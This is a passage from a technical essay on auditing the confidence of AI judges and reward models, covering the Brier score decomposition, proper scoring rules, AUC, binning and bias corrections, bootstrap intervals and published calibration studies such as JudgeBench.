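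### The same pattern in real confidence scores

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a milder version of the contrast between A and B. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and compared three signals of whether a model's answer was correct: the model's stated confidence, a probe applied before it answered, and agreement among ten sampled answers. The models correctly answered 28 percent of the 842 test questions for which all three signals were available.

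| Signal | ECE | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement among samples has twice the ECE of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution, and it has the best Brier score. The loss from its worse calibration is 0.006, while the gain in resolution is 0.032. (The terms do not add up exactly to the Brier scores because Ghosh and colleagues computed them from binned scores.)

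Stated confidence has a low ECE because its calibrated values stay near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, they never rose above 0.50. Ghosh and colleagues had registered a prediction that ECE would separate the three signals, with agreement the best calibrated. On the full test data, the ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, and the gap between best and worst was within sampling error. The sets of questions in this comparison differed somewhat between signals.

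These models answered questions rather than judging responses, and all came from one family. The 842 questions mix easy and hard sets, so some of the resolution in every row probably reflects which set a question came from, as with scores pooled across prompts.

### Log-loss and other scoring rules

Squared error is one way to penalize a probability forecast, but machine learning more often uses log-loss, the logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that if an event has true probability q, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than q. A rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with first stating this property clearly, in 1956.

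Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper rule has a decomposition like Murphy's. Let S(p, q) be the expected penalty for forecasting p when the true probability is q. Someone who knows q and forecasts it still expects a penalty of

e(q) = S(q, q)

which is the entropy for that rule. Forecasting p instead costs an extra

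d(p, q) = S(p, q) − S(q, q)

which is the divergence, and it is never negative. The mean penalty is then

Σ (n_k/N) d(p_k, f_k) − Σ (n_k/N) d(b, f_k) + e(b)

The three terms are again calibration error, resolution and uncertainty, and the proof takes the same two steps. In the group with frequency f_k, giving everyone the forecast c produces an average penalty of S(c, f_k) = d(c, f_k) + e(f_k). Averaged over all groups, setting c = p_k gives the judge's mean penalty, and setting c = b gives the penalty for always stating the base rate, which is e(b). Subtracting one from the other cancels the e(f_k) terms. For the Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)² and e(q) is q(1 − q), so the general formula reduces to Murphy's.

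For log-loss, e is Shannon's entropy and d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

e(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

d(p, q) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Resolution is e(b) minus the average of e(f_k). This is the entropy of the outcome before the score is known, minus the entropy that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between score and outcome, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive as a special case of their general identity. It is in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

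When half the responses are correct, the uncertainty is 1 bit per response. Judge A's score removes 0.007 bits of that uncertainty, and Judge B's removes 0.278. B's overconfidence adds 0.202 bits to its log-loss, which is therefore 1 − 0.278 + 0.202 = 0.924, compared with 0.993 for A. Recalibration lowers B's log-loss to 0.722.

Before recalibration, B's advantage over A is smaller under log-loss than under the Brier score because log-loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If B gave 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0.05 and 0.95, with the same frequencies, its Brier score would be 0.196, still much better than A's, but its log-loss would be 1.34, worse than A's and worse than stating the base rate every time. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is. Choosing a rule therefore partly means deciding how heavily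 to penalize confident mistakes.

The rules do agree that Judge B has more resolution than Judge A. Bröcker calls one forecast sufficient for another if someone who has the first could imitate the second by adding random noise, and proved that adding noise in this way cannot increase resolution under any strictly proper rule. Anyone with B's scores can imitate A by swapping a random 5/12 of B's high half with a random 5/12 of its low half. The new high group is correct with frequency (7/12) × 0.80 + (5/12) × 0.20 = 0.55, and the new low group with frequency 0.45, the same as for Judge A. If neither of two judges could imitate the other, the rules might rank their resolutions differently.

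### Accuracy and sharpness

Accuracy depends on a threshold. If an auditor counts a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "correct", the verdicts are right 55 percent of the time for Judge A and 80 percent for Judge B. But if B had given 0.60 and 0.95 to the same two halves, every score would be above 0.5, so B would accept everything and be right only half the time. Its resolution would still be 0.09, and raising the threshold to 0.7 would restore its accuracy to 80 percent.

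Judges with equal accuracy can also differ in resolution. The two pairwise judges were both right 80 percent of the time, but their outcome resolutions were 0.09 and 0.1125.

Sharpness is how extreme the scores are. It is easy to mistake for resolution because a judge that uses the whole scale appears to distinguish between responses. *Forecast verification* defines sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, so it can be measured without labels. A judge that assigns 0.05 or 0.95 by coin toss is as sharp as Judge B, but half the responses at each score are correct, so its resolution is zero and its Brier score is 0.4525. A judge that gave 0.49 and 0.51 to B's two halves of the responses would have almost no sharpness but the same resolution as B.

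When scores are calibrated, each score equals the observed frequency of the outcome among the items given that score, so the variance of the scores, a natural measure of sharpness, equals RES. Judge A's scores have a variance of 0.0025, which is also its resolution. Judge B's scores have a variance of 0.2025 before recalibration and 0.09, which is its resolution, afterward. An auditor can therefore treat the variance of the scores as resolution only after establishing that the scores are calibrated.

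### AUC

AUC is closer to resolution than accuracy or sharpness is. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores changes neither AUC nor resolution, and both are higher for B (AUC 0.80) than for A (AUC 0.55). But AUC and resolution can rank other pairs of judges differently.

Suppose one judge identifies 200 responses that are certainly correct and gives the other 800 the same score. Of those 800, 300 are correct, a frequency of 0.375. The judge's resolution is 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.0625. Its AUC is 0.70, because 200 of the 500 correct responses score higher than every incorrect one and the other 300 tie with all of them. A second judge splits the responses into halves with frequencies of 0.26 and 0.74. Its AUC is higher, at 0.74, but its resolution is lower, at 0.0576. The first judge would be better for accepting some responses without review, and the second for ordering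 random pairs.

Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, prove a similar result for the Gini index, a close relative of AUC, and recommend Murphy's term for choosing between predictors. They extend Hand's 2009 objection to AUC. AUC amounts to averaging the loss from mistakes over many assumptions about how serious a false alarm is relative to a miss, and the weight on each assumption depends on the classifier's own scores. Comparing two classifiers by AUC therefore applies a different standard to each, although the application should determine how serious each mistake is.

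Unlike resolution, AUC does not depend on the base rate. If 900 of the 1,000 responses were correct, and Judge B still gave its high score to 80 percent of correct responses and 20 percent of incorrect ones, its AUC would stay at 0.80. The high group would contain 740 responses, 720 of them correct, and the low group would contain 260, 180 of them correct. Resolution would fall from 0.09 to 0.015. Dividing by UNC only partly corrects for this, since the ratio would still fall from 36 to 17 percent. Resolution describes a judge on a particular mix of responses, so an auditor who expects the mix to change should report AUC beside it.

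### The judge that is always wrong

Suppose a judge gives 0 to every correct response and 1 to every incorrect one. The frequency of correct responses is 1 at a score of 0 and 0 at a score of 1, and both are 0.50 from the base rate. RES squares this distance, so its direction has no effect, and RES reaches its maximum of 0.25, equal to UNC. REL and the Brier score are both 1, and the AUC is 0.

A judge that is always wrong has perfect resolution, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse its scores and have a perfect judge. *The Attributes of Forecast Systems* (Toth, Talagrand and Zhu, 2005) describes a weather model that predicts heavy snow whenever rain is coming and light snow whenever it will stay dry. Its developers may be content, since a lookup table would turn its output into excellent forecasts, but a user who takes the forecasts at face value could come to serious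 harm. With AI judges, the most likely cause of reversed scores is a misread scale, such as a rubric on which 1 is the best grade. Best-of-N selection with reversed scores would pick the worst response every time.

Resolution also doesn't require the frequencies to rise or fall steadily with the score. If a judge gives 0.1 to 250 correct responses, 0.5 to all 500 incorrect ones and 0.9 to the other 250 correct ones, its resolution is again 0.25, while its AUC is 0.50, the same as for random scores. Someone can use these scores to identify every correct response, but only if they know that both 0.1 and 0.9 indicate a correct one.

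An auditor can catch these cases by looking at the frequencies in order of score. Prati and Johari also analyse a version of the decomposition that uses isotonic regression, which replaces the observed frequencies with the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. For the judge that is always wrong, this curve is flat at 0.50, so resolution drops from 0.25 to zero and calibration error becomes 0.75. Resolution computed this way is never larger than Murphy's, and it excludes information that a user could get only by reversing the scores.

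## Estimating the terms from a limited set of labels

The formulas for calibration error and resolution assume that the auditor knows how often responses are correct at each score. In practice people have to label the responses, and a few hundred labels give only rough frequencies. Chance differences between those frequencies look like resolution, so a careless estimate can credit a judge with information that it doesn't have. The procedure has six steps:

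1. Set aside labels for the audit that nobody has used to tune the judge.
2. Group the scores without looking at the labels.
3. Compute the observed frequency in each group, and from these the raw terms.
4. Subtract the amount that chance alone would add to each term.
5. Resample whole prompts to get an interval.
6. To compare two judges, run both on the same items and put the interval on the difference.

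### Splitting the labels

If someone has already used a label to revise the judge's prompt or fit a recalibration, the judge will look better on that case than on new ones. The labels used for these changes and the labels used for the audit should come from different prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

The frequencies raise a similar problem. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that computing the terms from a single sample overstates what recalibration could achieve. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado estimate the frequencies from separate labels or by cross-fitting. In cross-fitting, the auditor divides the data into, say, five parts and predicts each part with frequencies from the other four.

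Cross-fitting errs in the opposite direction, underestimating resolution. Suppose a judge's scores carry no information, so their true resolution is zero, and the auditor has 350 labelled pairs and ten bins. The cross-fitted resolution averages −0.008, because noisy frequencies predict new labels worse than the base rate does. The single-sample estimate averages +0.006. When labels are scarce, it is usually better to compute the terms from all of them, subtract the bias, and keep cross-fitting as a check.

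### How many bins

Reward models and averaged judge scores rarely repeat a value, so the auditor has to choose bins, and the choice affects the answer.

A calibrated judge whose scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 has a true resolution of 0.030. The table shows the average resolution estimate from 350 responses, half of them correct, grouped into equally full bins. The last column is for a judge whose scores are random.

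| Bins | True resolution between bins | Average estimate, informative judge | Average estimate, random judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| 350 | 0.030 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Two bins are too few because they hide differences between responses in the same bin. Five bins capture nearly all the resolution, and adding more mostly adds noise. A random judge with 50 bins looks as good as the informative judge with ten. In the last row, every response has its own bin, and the estimate equals the uncertainty term for both judges.

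In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe found that the calibration and resolution terms both grew with the number of bins in 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature. With few bins, the three terms of the decomposition added up to as much as 25 percent more than the actual Brier score. Prati and Johari explain that this happens because the binned terms apply to a different forecaster, one who replaces each score with the average of its bin.

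Equal-width bins can lead to underestimates of an AI judge's resolution, because AI judges' scores tend to fall in a narrow range. Suppose a judge gives 0.82 to half the responses, of which 60 percent are correct, and 0.88 to the other half, of which 90 percent are correct. Its resolution is 0.0225. With ten equal-width bins, every response falls in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, so the estimated resolution is zero. Bins with equal numbers of responses would separate the two halves.

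Stephenson and colleagues recover part of such a loss by adding two within-bin terms to the resolution:

generalized RES = RES − (variance of scores within bins) + 2 × (covariance of scores and outcomes within bins)

In the example this is 0 − 0.0009 + 0.0090 = 0.0081. It falls short of 0.0225 because the scores inside the bin are badly scaled, differing by 0.06 while the frequencies differ by 0.30. If the scores were calibrated, the two terms would restore the full 0.0225.

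### How much resolution chance produces

To derive the last column of the table, suppose the scores are unrelated to correctness, so that every response is correct with probability b whichever of K fixed bins it falls in. The observed frequency f_k in a bin of n_k responses then varies around b with variance b(1 − b)/n_k. Resolution weights each bin by n_k/N, which cancels the n_k in the variance, so each bin adds b(1 − b)/N on average, whatever its size. The K bins together add Kb(1 − b)/N on average.

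This counts distances from the true base rate, but the auditor measures them from the sample's base rate b̂. Since b̂ is the weighted average of the f_k,

Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − b̂)² = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − b)² − (b̂ − b)²

The last term averages b(1 − b)/N, so

expected RES with no information = (K − 1) b(1 − b)/N

With 350 pairs, ten bins and a first response that is better half the time, a random judge's expected resolution estimate is 9 × 0.25/350 = 0.0064. A judge that gives bare verdicts and is right 58 percent of the time has the same true outcome resolution, 0.08². The random judge's estimate exceeds 0.012 in about one audit in twenty, and 0.012 is the true resolution of a bare-verdict judge that is right 61 percent of the time.

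Entering each pair in both orders doubles the number of rows but adds no labels. Ten symmetric bins then contain only five independent frequencies, and the base rate is exactly one half, so the expected value is 5 × 0.25/350 = 0.0036. An auditor who uses the row count, N = 700, in the formula gets 0.0032, which is slightly too low.

### Subtracting the bias

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the usual estimates overstate calibration error, understate the uncertainty term, and can err in either direction on resolution. The resolution estimate is usually too high, but it can be too low for a nearly perfect judge, because the frequencies within bins hardly vary and the error in the base rate dominates.

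Their correction subtracts an estimate of the chance variation. The formulas, which Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out in full, can be written as

C = (1/N) Σ n_k f_k(1 − f_k)/(n_k − 1)

D = b̂(1 − b̂)/(N − 1)

REL′ = REL − C

RES′ = RES − C + D

UNC′ = UNC + D

C estimates how much the bin frequencies vary by chance, and D estimates the same for the base rate. Both cancel in REL′ − RES′ + UNC′, so the total does not change. The sum for C leaves out bins with a single response, because variance cannot be estimated from one outcome. Ferro and Fricker proved that no decomposition can remove the bias entirely.

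Siegert tested the formulas on simulated forecasts with a true resolution of 0.0292. Over 100 samples of 250 forecasts each, the raw estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected estimate was too low by 0.0003. The correction does not reduce the scatter, however, and the corrected estimates still had a standard deviation of 0.0085, almost 30 percent of the true value.

The correction matters more for the smaller of the two terms. For ten years of daily temperature forecasts, it cut Siegert's estimate of calibration error from 0.0009 to 0.0004 but changed resolution only from 0.0542 to 0.0537. So even in a large audit, a good judge's estimated calibration error can be mostly noise.

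A corrected term can be negative, which means that the frequencies vary no more than they would by chance. This happens slightly more than half the time for a random judge. An auditor who averages results over several datasets should keep the negative values, because setting them to zero brings back the upward bias.

ECE needs its own correction because estimates of it are biased upward. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, trace this bias to the absolute value. If the true gap at some score is 0.01, estimates of it fall on both sides of zero, and taking absolute values makes the negative ones positive. In their illustration, the average absolute estimate at that score is 0.025. Where the true gap is 0.045, the average is 0.047, because few estimates fall below zero. The calibrated judge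 in the table has a true ECE of zero, but its estimated ECE would be about 0.06 with ten bins and 350 labels.

The correction that removed the most bias in their simulations shrinks all the estimated gaps by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus sampling noise would on average produce the observed ECE. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also point out that the bias is larger in smaller groups. A judge may therefore seem worse calibrated on medical questions than on coding questions only because the audit contains fewer medical questions.

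### Letting the outcomes set the bins

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) presents CORP, a method that doesn't require choosing bins. CORP uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to fit an isotonic regression, a curve that never falls. The table shows the result for ten responses.

| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
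|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) or not (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm sorts the responses by score and starts with each one as its own block. Moving to the right, it merges two neighbouring blocks whenever the left one has the higher frequency. It first merges the correct response at 0.30 with the incorrect one at 0.40, which gives a frequency of 1/2. The next response, at 0.50, is also incorrect, so it joins the block and lowers the frequency to 1/3.

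The responses at 0.60 and 0.70 are both correct, so the algorithm leaves them separate until it reaches the incorrect response at 0.80. Merging 0.70 with 0.80 gives a frequency of 1/2, which is below the 1 at 0.60, so the algorithm merges that response too, and the block of three has a frequency of 2/3. The last two responses are correct and need no merging.

The terms are then differences between Brier scores. The Brier score is 0.185 for the original scores, 0.133 for the fitted frequencies, and 0.250 for the base rate of one half. Calibration error is 0.185 − 0.133 = 0.052, and resolution is 0.250 − 0.133 = 0.117.

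Two auditors who apply CORP to the same data will always get the same answer, whereas with binning the answer can depend on how many bins they choose. For one set of rain forecasts at Niamey, in Niger, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the plot of observed frequency against forecast looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The CORP terms also combine exactly to give the Brier score, and they are never negative.

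But the method uses the outcomes to choose its blocks, so it fits some of the noise. In the example, the two lowest-scored responses have a fitted frequency of 0 and the two highest a frequency of 1, each estimated from two labels. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) describes this overfitting at the ends of the scale and suggests merging the outermost blocks with their neighbours. Merging at both ends of the example leaves two blocks of five responses, with frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8, and lowers the resolution from 0.117 to 0.090.

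The size of the problem depends on how many blocks the fit creates. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical result that the expected number of blocks grows only as the logarithm of N when the scores carry no information. In that case, the bias formula for fixed bins holds with K replaced by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 350 distinct scores this sum is 6.4, so a random judge shows an average resolution of 0.0039, less than with ten fixed bins. For ten scores the average is 0.048, a large part of the 0.117 in the example.

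Informative scores can produce more blocks, but Rossellini and colleagues proved that N labels allow at most about 0.88 × N^(2/3) blocks, or about 44 for 350 labels. The number is limited because each block must have a different frequency and there are few fractions with small denominators.

The estimate of calibration error also depends on how it is computed from the fit. In the example, the mean squared gap between the scores and the fitted frequencies is 0.012, while CORP's estimate is 0.052. The two calculations would agree if the auditor knew the true frequencies. In an example from *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which uses a different loss scale, the true value was 1.227, the gap-based estimate was 0.993, and the difference-based estimate was 1.259.

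Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, fit a straight line because they consider isotonic fits too prone to overfitting for significance tests. Under the Brier score, resolution is then the uncertainty term times the squared correlation between score and outcome. With 350 balanced labels, a random judge's estimated resolution averages only 0.0007. A straight line misses any resolution that comes from a curved relation, so this method suits small audits better than large ones.

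### Intervals when responses share a prompt

A bootstrap, as Lane describes it, draws new datasets of the same size from the original with replacement and recomputes the measure on each. The usual version draws individual cases, which assumes the cases are independent. Siegert's variance formulas and the CORP uncertainty bands rely on similar assumptions.

Responses to the same prompt are not independent. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, where 90 and 30 percent of responses were correct, the variance between prompts is 0.09 out of a total of 0.24, so the correlation between two responses to the same prompt is 0.375. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the overall frequency is 1 + (m − 1) × 0.375 times what it would be if the responses were independent, or about 4.4 times for ten responses. A thousand responses to 100 prompts estimate the base rate only as precisely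 as about 230 independent responses would.

The auditor should therefore sample prompts and include all the responses, labels and repeated judge runs for each one. Prompts with many more responses than others will dominate the result. Weighting each response by one over the number of responses to its prompt makes all prompts count equally. Merkle and Hartman (2018) faced the same problem with questions that stayed open for different lengths of time, and extended Murphy's decomposition to weighted forecasts in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

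Each resample adds chance variation to what is already in the data, so even corrected estimates from the resamples cluster around the raw resolution instead of the corrected one. A simple remedy is to centre the interval on the corrected estimate from the original data and use the resamples only for its width, extending it two standard deviations of the resampled estimates in each direction.

Shared prompts also weaken the bias correction. If a random judge gives all ten responses to a prompt the same score, chance produces 4.4 times as much resolution as the formula assumes, so the correction removes less than a quarter of it. When every prompt has the same number of responses, the auditor can estimate the chance level by repeatedly shuffling the prompts' scores, keeping each prompt's set intact, and averaging the resulting resolutions.

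### Comparing two judges

Two judges scored on the same pairs may differ clearly even if their intervals overlap, because they tend to get the same hard pairs wrong. Suppose one judge is right on 80 percent of pairs and another on 75 percent, and neither judge's confidence helps predict which pairs it gets right. Their outcome resolutions are 0.0900 and 0.0625. If each judges its own 400 pairs, the difference of 0.0275 has a standard error of 0.016, which is too large to rule out chance. If both judge the same 400 pairs and are both right on 72 percent of them, the standard error falls to 0.009, and the difference is about three standard errors.

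The auditor can use this advantage in a bootstrap by computing both resolutions on each resample and recording the difference. Both judges need the same binning and bias correction. Otherwise, noise alone would give a reward model with 50 bins a higher estimated resolution than a judge with five distinct scores.

Testing resolution separately can also reveal differences that a comparison of Brier scores would miss. Dimitriadis and Puke compared inflation forecasts by professionals and consumers. The two groups were similarly calibrated and their overall scores typically did not differ significantly, but the professionals had significantly better resolution.

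### How many labels

A true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual 5 percent significance level. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so telling 0.0900 from 0.0625 takes about 340 pairs if both judges are tested on the same pairs, or about 1,080 pairs per judge if they are tested on different ones.

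Resolution on the correctness event, which measures whether a judge's confidence identifies its doubtful verdicts, is usually smaller and harder to pin down. In a large sample of independent cases, the variance of an estimated resolution is approximately

(1/N) × [variance of (f − b)² + 4 × mean of (f − b)² f(1 − f)]

where f is the true frequency at each case's score. Take two judges that are both right 80 percent of the time and use two confidence levels equally often. One is the earlier judge that is right 95 and 65 percent of the time at its two levels, with a resolution of 0.0225. The other is right 90 and 70 percent of the time, a resolution of 0.0100. Telling them apart on separate items takes about 920 labelled verdicts for each judge, and a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many.

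These figures are for one verdict per prompt. With ten verdicts per prompt, a correlation as strong as in the easy-and-hard example, and the same confidence for every verdict on a prompt, the number of labels needed would rise from 920 to about 4,000, spread over 400 prompts. An auditor who wants to measure resolution across prompts with a fixed labelling budget should therefore label one response to each of many prompts. An audit of best-of-N selection can't do this, because it has to compare several responses to the same prompt.

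## What has been found about the confidence of AI judges

Studies of AI judges' confidence usually report its calibration. Of three recent studies, only the newest reports resolution. Another gives AUC in an appendix, and the third gives neither, although readers can calculate limits on the resolution from its published figures.

### Overconfidence on difficult pairs

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues asked 14 language models which of two responses was better and how confident they were. They used the 350 pairs in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a deliberately difficult benchmark. To build it, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept only those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences in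 style.

Tian and colleagues compared the judges' confidence with how often their verdicts were right (the correctness event). For stated confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo, and most judges were clearly overconfident. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's judges.

The judges differ in ECE mostly because they differ in accuracy. A judge's average stated confidence can be no higher than its accuracy plus its ECE, and equals that sum if the judge is overconfident at every confidence level. For 13 of the 14 judges, the sum lies between 82 and 95 percent, while accuracy ranges from 20 to 77 percent. Good and bad judges apparently stated similar confidence, so ranking them by ECE is nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy, and doesn't show whose confidence best indicates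 which verdicts are wrong.

The lowest accuracies were 42 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, 39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 27 for GPT-4.1-nano and 20 for Mistral-Nemo. These are below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, probably because of JudgeBench's scoring rule. Tan and colleagues run each judge twice, swapping the responses the second time. They count a pair as right only if the judge prefers the correct response both times, or prefers it once and declares a tie once. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random is right on 25 percent of pairs, and one that always picks the first response is never right.

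Tian and colleagues do not state their rule, but it was probably this one. Their accuracy for GPT-4o, 50 percent, is close to the 51 percent that Tan and colleagues found with a plain prompt. Also, if Mistral-Nemo had actually chosen the wrong response in 80 percent of pairs, reversing its verdicts would make it the most accurate of the 14 judges.

If they did use this rule, their figures overstate the judges' calibration error, because each judge stated its confidence in a single verdict and the rule scores two verdicts together. The judge in the earlier example always states 80 percent, and is right on 95 of 100 pairs in one order and on 65 in the other. Its confidence matches the accuracy of its individual verdicts. But it can be right in both orders on at most 65 pairs, so the rule would give it an ECE of at least 0.15.

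### Working out resolution from a published table

Tian and colleagues report accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. They do not report resolution, but these four numbers limit the values it can take.

Let w_k be the share of verdicts in bin k, and d_k the gap between confidence and accuracy there. ECE is the average of |d_k|, and REL is the average of d_k². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so REL is at least ECE². If D is the largest gap, then d_k² is at most D × |d_k| in every bin, so REL is at most D × ECE:

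ECE² ≤ REL ≤ D × ECE

Murphy's decomposition, rearranged, turns this into a range for resolution:

RES = REL + UNC − Brier

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of 76.9 percent gives an uncertainty term of 0.769 × 0.231 = 0.178. Its ECE is 0.121 and its largest gap is 0.40, so REL lies between 0.015 and 0.048. Resolution equals REL plus the uncertainty term minus the Brier score of 0.13, so it lies between 0.062 and 0.096. The table shows the same calculation for four judges.

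| Judge and type of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Largest gap | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, stated | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.400 | 0.13 | 0.062 to 0.096 |
| Qwen3-235B, stated | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.635 | 0.16 | 0.029 to 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3, token probability | 48.3% | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.504 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, token probability | 43.4% | 0.535 | 0.540 | 0.532 | 0.000 to 0.003 |

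DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B have almost the same accuracy and ECE, but DeepSeek-R1 has the better Brier score. That could be because its confidence better separates its correct judgments from its errors, or because Qwen3-235B's confidence is far off in a few bins, which raises REL without raising ECE. The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the published figures which judge's confidence better predicts its errors.

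For the other two judges, the largest gap is almost the same as the average gap, which leaves little doubt. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy and ECE add to 99 percent, so its token probabilities were nearly always close to 1, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They are practically useless for deciding which verdicts a person should check, at least when grouped into these bins, though differences between 0.99 and 0.999 might still carry some information.

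The ranges are somewhat less precise than they look. Tian and colleagues rounded the Brier scores for stated confidence to two decimals, which can move either end by up to 0.005. If they computed the Brier score from unbinned confidence, as is usual, the calculation gives the generalized resolution of Stephenson and colleagues, which includes variation within bins. With only 350 pairs, chance alone could also add a few thousandths. Readers could compute the resolution directly if researchers published the number of verdicts and the accuracy in each bin.

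When DeepSeek-R1 judged each pair ten times and took the majority verdict, its accuracy rose to 85 percent and its ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.07. But the resolution of its confidence is known only to lie between 0.022 and 0.067, so it was probably no higher than before and may well have been lower. The higher accuracy would explain part of any fall, because it leaves fewer errors to detect.

Tian and colleagues object that the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and propose a new measure, the TH-Score. It looks only at verdicts with confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale:

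TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in that range

This mixes the two as well. Suppose a judge states 95 percent every time and is right 80 percent of the time. Its confidence has no resolution, yet the formula gives it 35. The published scores are about half what the formula gives, and on that scale the judge would get 17.5, level with the best of the 14. (Which judge that was is unclear, because two of the study's tables give the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B the opposite way round.)

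### The same judge on an easier benchmark

Judges that state roughly the same confidence whatever their accuracy should look calibrated on benchmarks where their accuracy happens to match that confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in eight judges tested on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, an easier benchmark made up largely of chat and human preferences. The ECE of stated confidence was below 0.08 for all eight judges on RewardBench and between 0.11 and 0.26 on JudgeBench.

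The clearest case is J1-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason before giving a verdict. It was right on 84 percent of RewardBench pairs with an ECE of 0.007, so its average stated confidence must have been within a point of its accuracy. On JudgeBench its accuracy fell to 55 percent and its ECE rose to 0.263, so its average confidence was at most 81 percent. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on JudgeBench, its average confidence fell by only about three points while its accuracy fell by about 30. Almost any auditor who tested it only on RewardBench would have been satisfied with its calibration.

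Radharapu and colleagues proposed replacing the judge's stated confidence with a linear probe, which uses the activations in a middle layer at the last token to predict whether the verdict is right. They trained the probe on 4,000 verdicts from other benchmarks, using the Brier score as the loss. The probe needs only one run of the judge, whereas measuring agreement among samples took ten.

On JudgeBench, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence for nearly every judge. For seven of the judges, an appendix also gives the AUC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

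| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 55% | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 55% | 0.263 | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| Llama-70B | 64% | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 67% | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 78% | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| Qwen-32B | 80% | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
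| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

Averaged over the seven judges, the probe cut ECE from 0.157 to 0.091 but raised AUC only from 0.604 to 0.616. With 620 test pairs, an AUC near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.02, so most of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. On these pairs, the probe mainly lowered the scores to a more realistic level. It was hardly better than the judge's own statement at identifying wrong verdicts, and for the two smallest judges neither was much better than guessing.

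The probe has the opposite problem on RewardBench, where it was worse calibrated than stated confidence for all eight judges, with an ECE of 0.190 for J1-Llama-8B. Radharapu and colleagues call the probe conservative and argue that this is desirable where mistakes have serious consequences. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned the accuracy level in its training data. J1-Llama-8B was right on 54 to 72 percent of pairs in the benchmarks used for training. If the probe was underconfident throughout on RewardBench, its average score there was about 0.65, which is inside that range and 0.19 below the judge's actual accuracy of 84 percent. Stated confidence and the probe are each calibrated for one mix of cases, so an audit on another mix will find them miscalibrated.

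### A calibrated judge with little resolution

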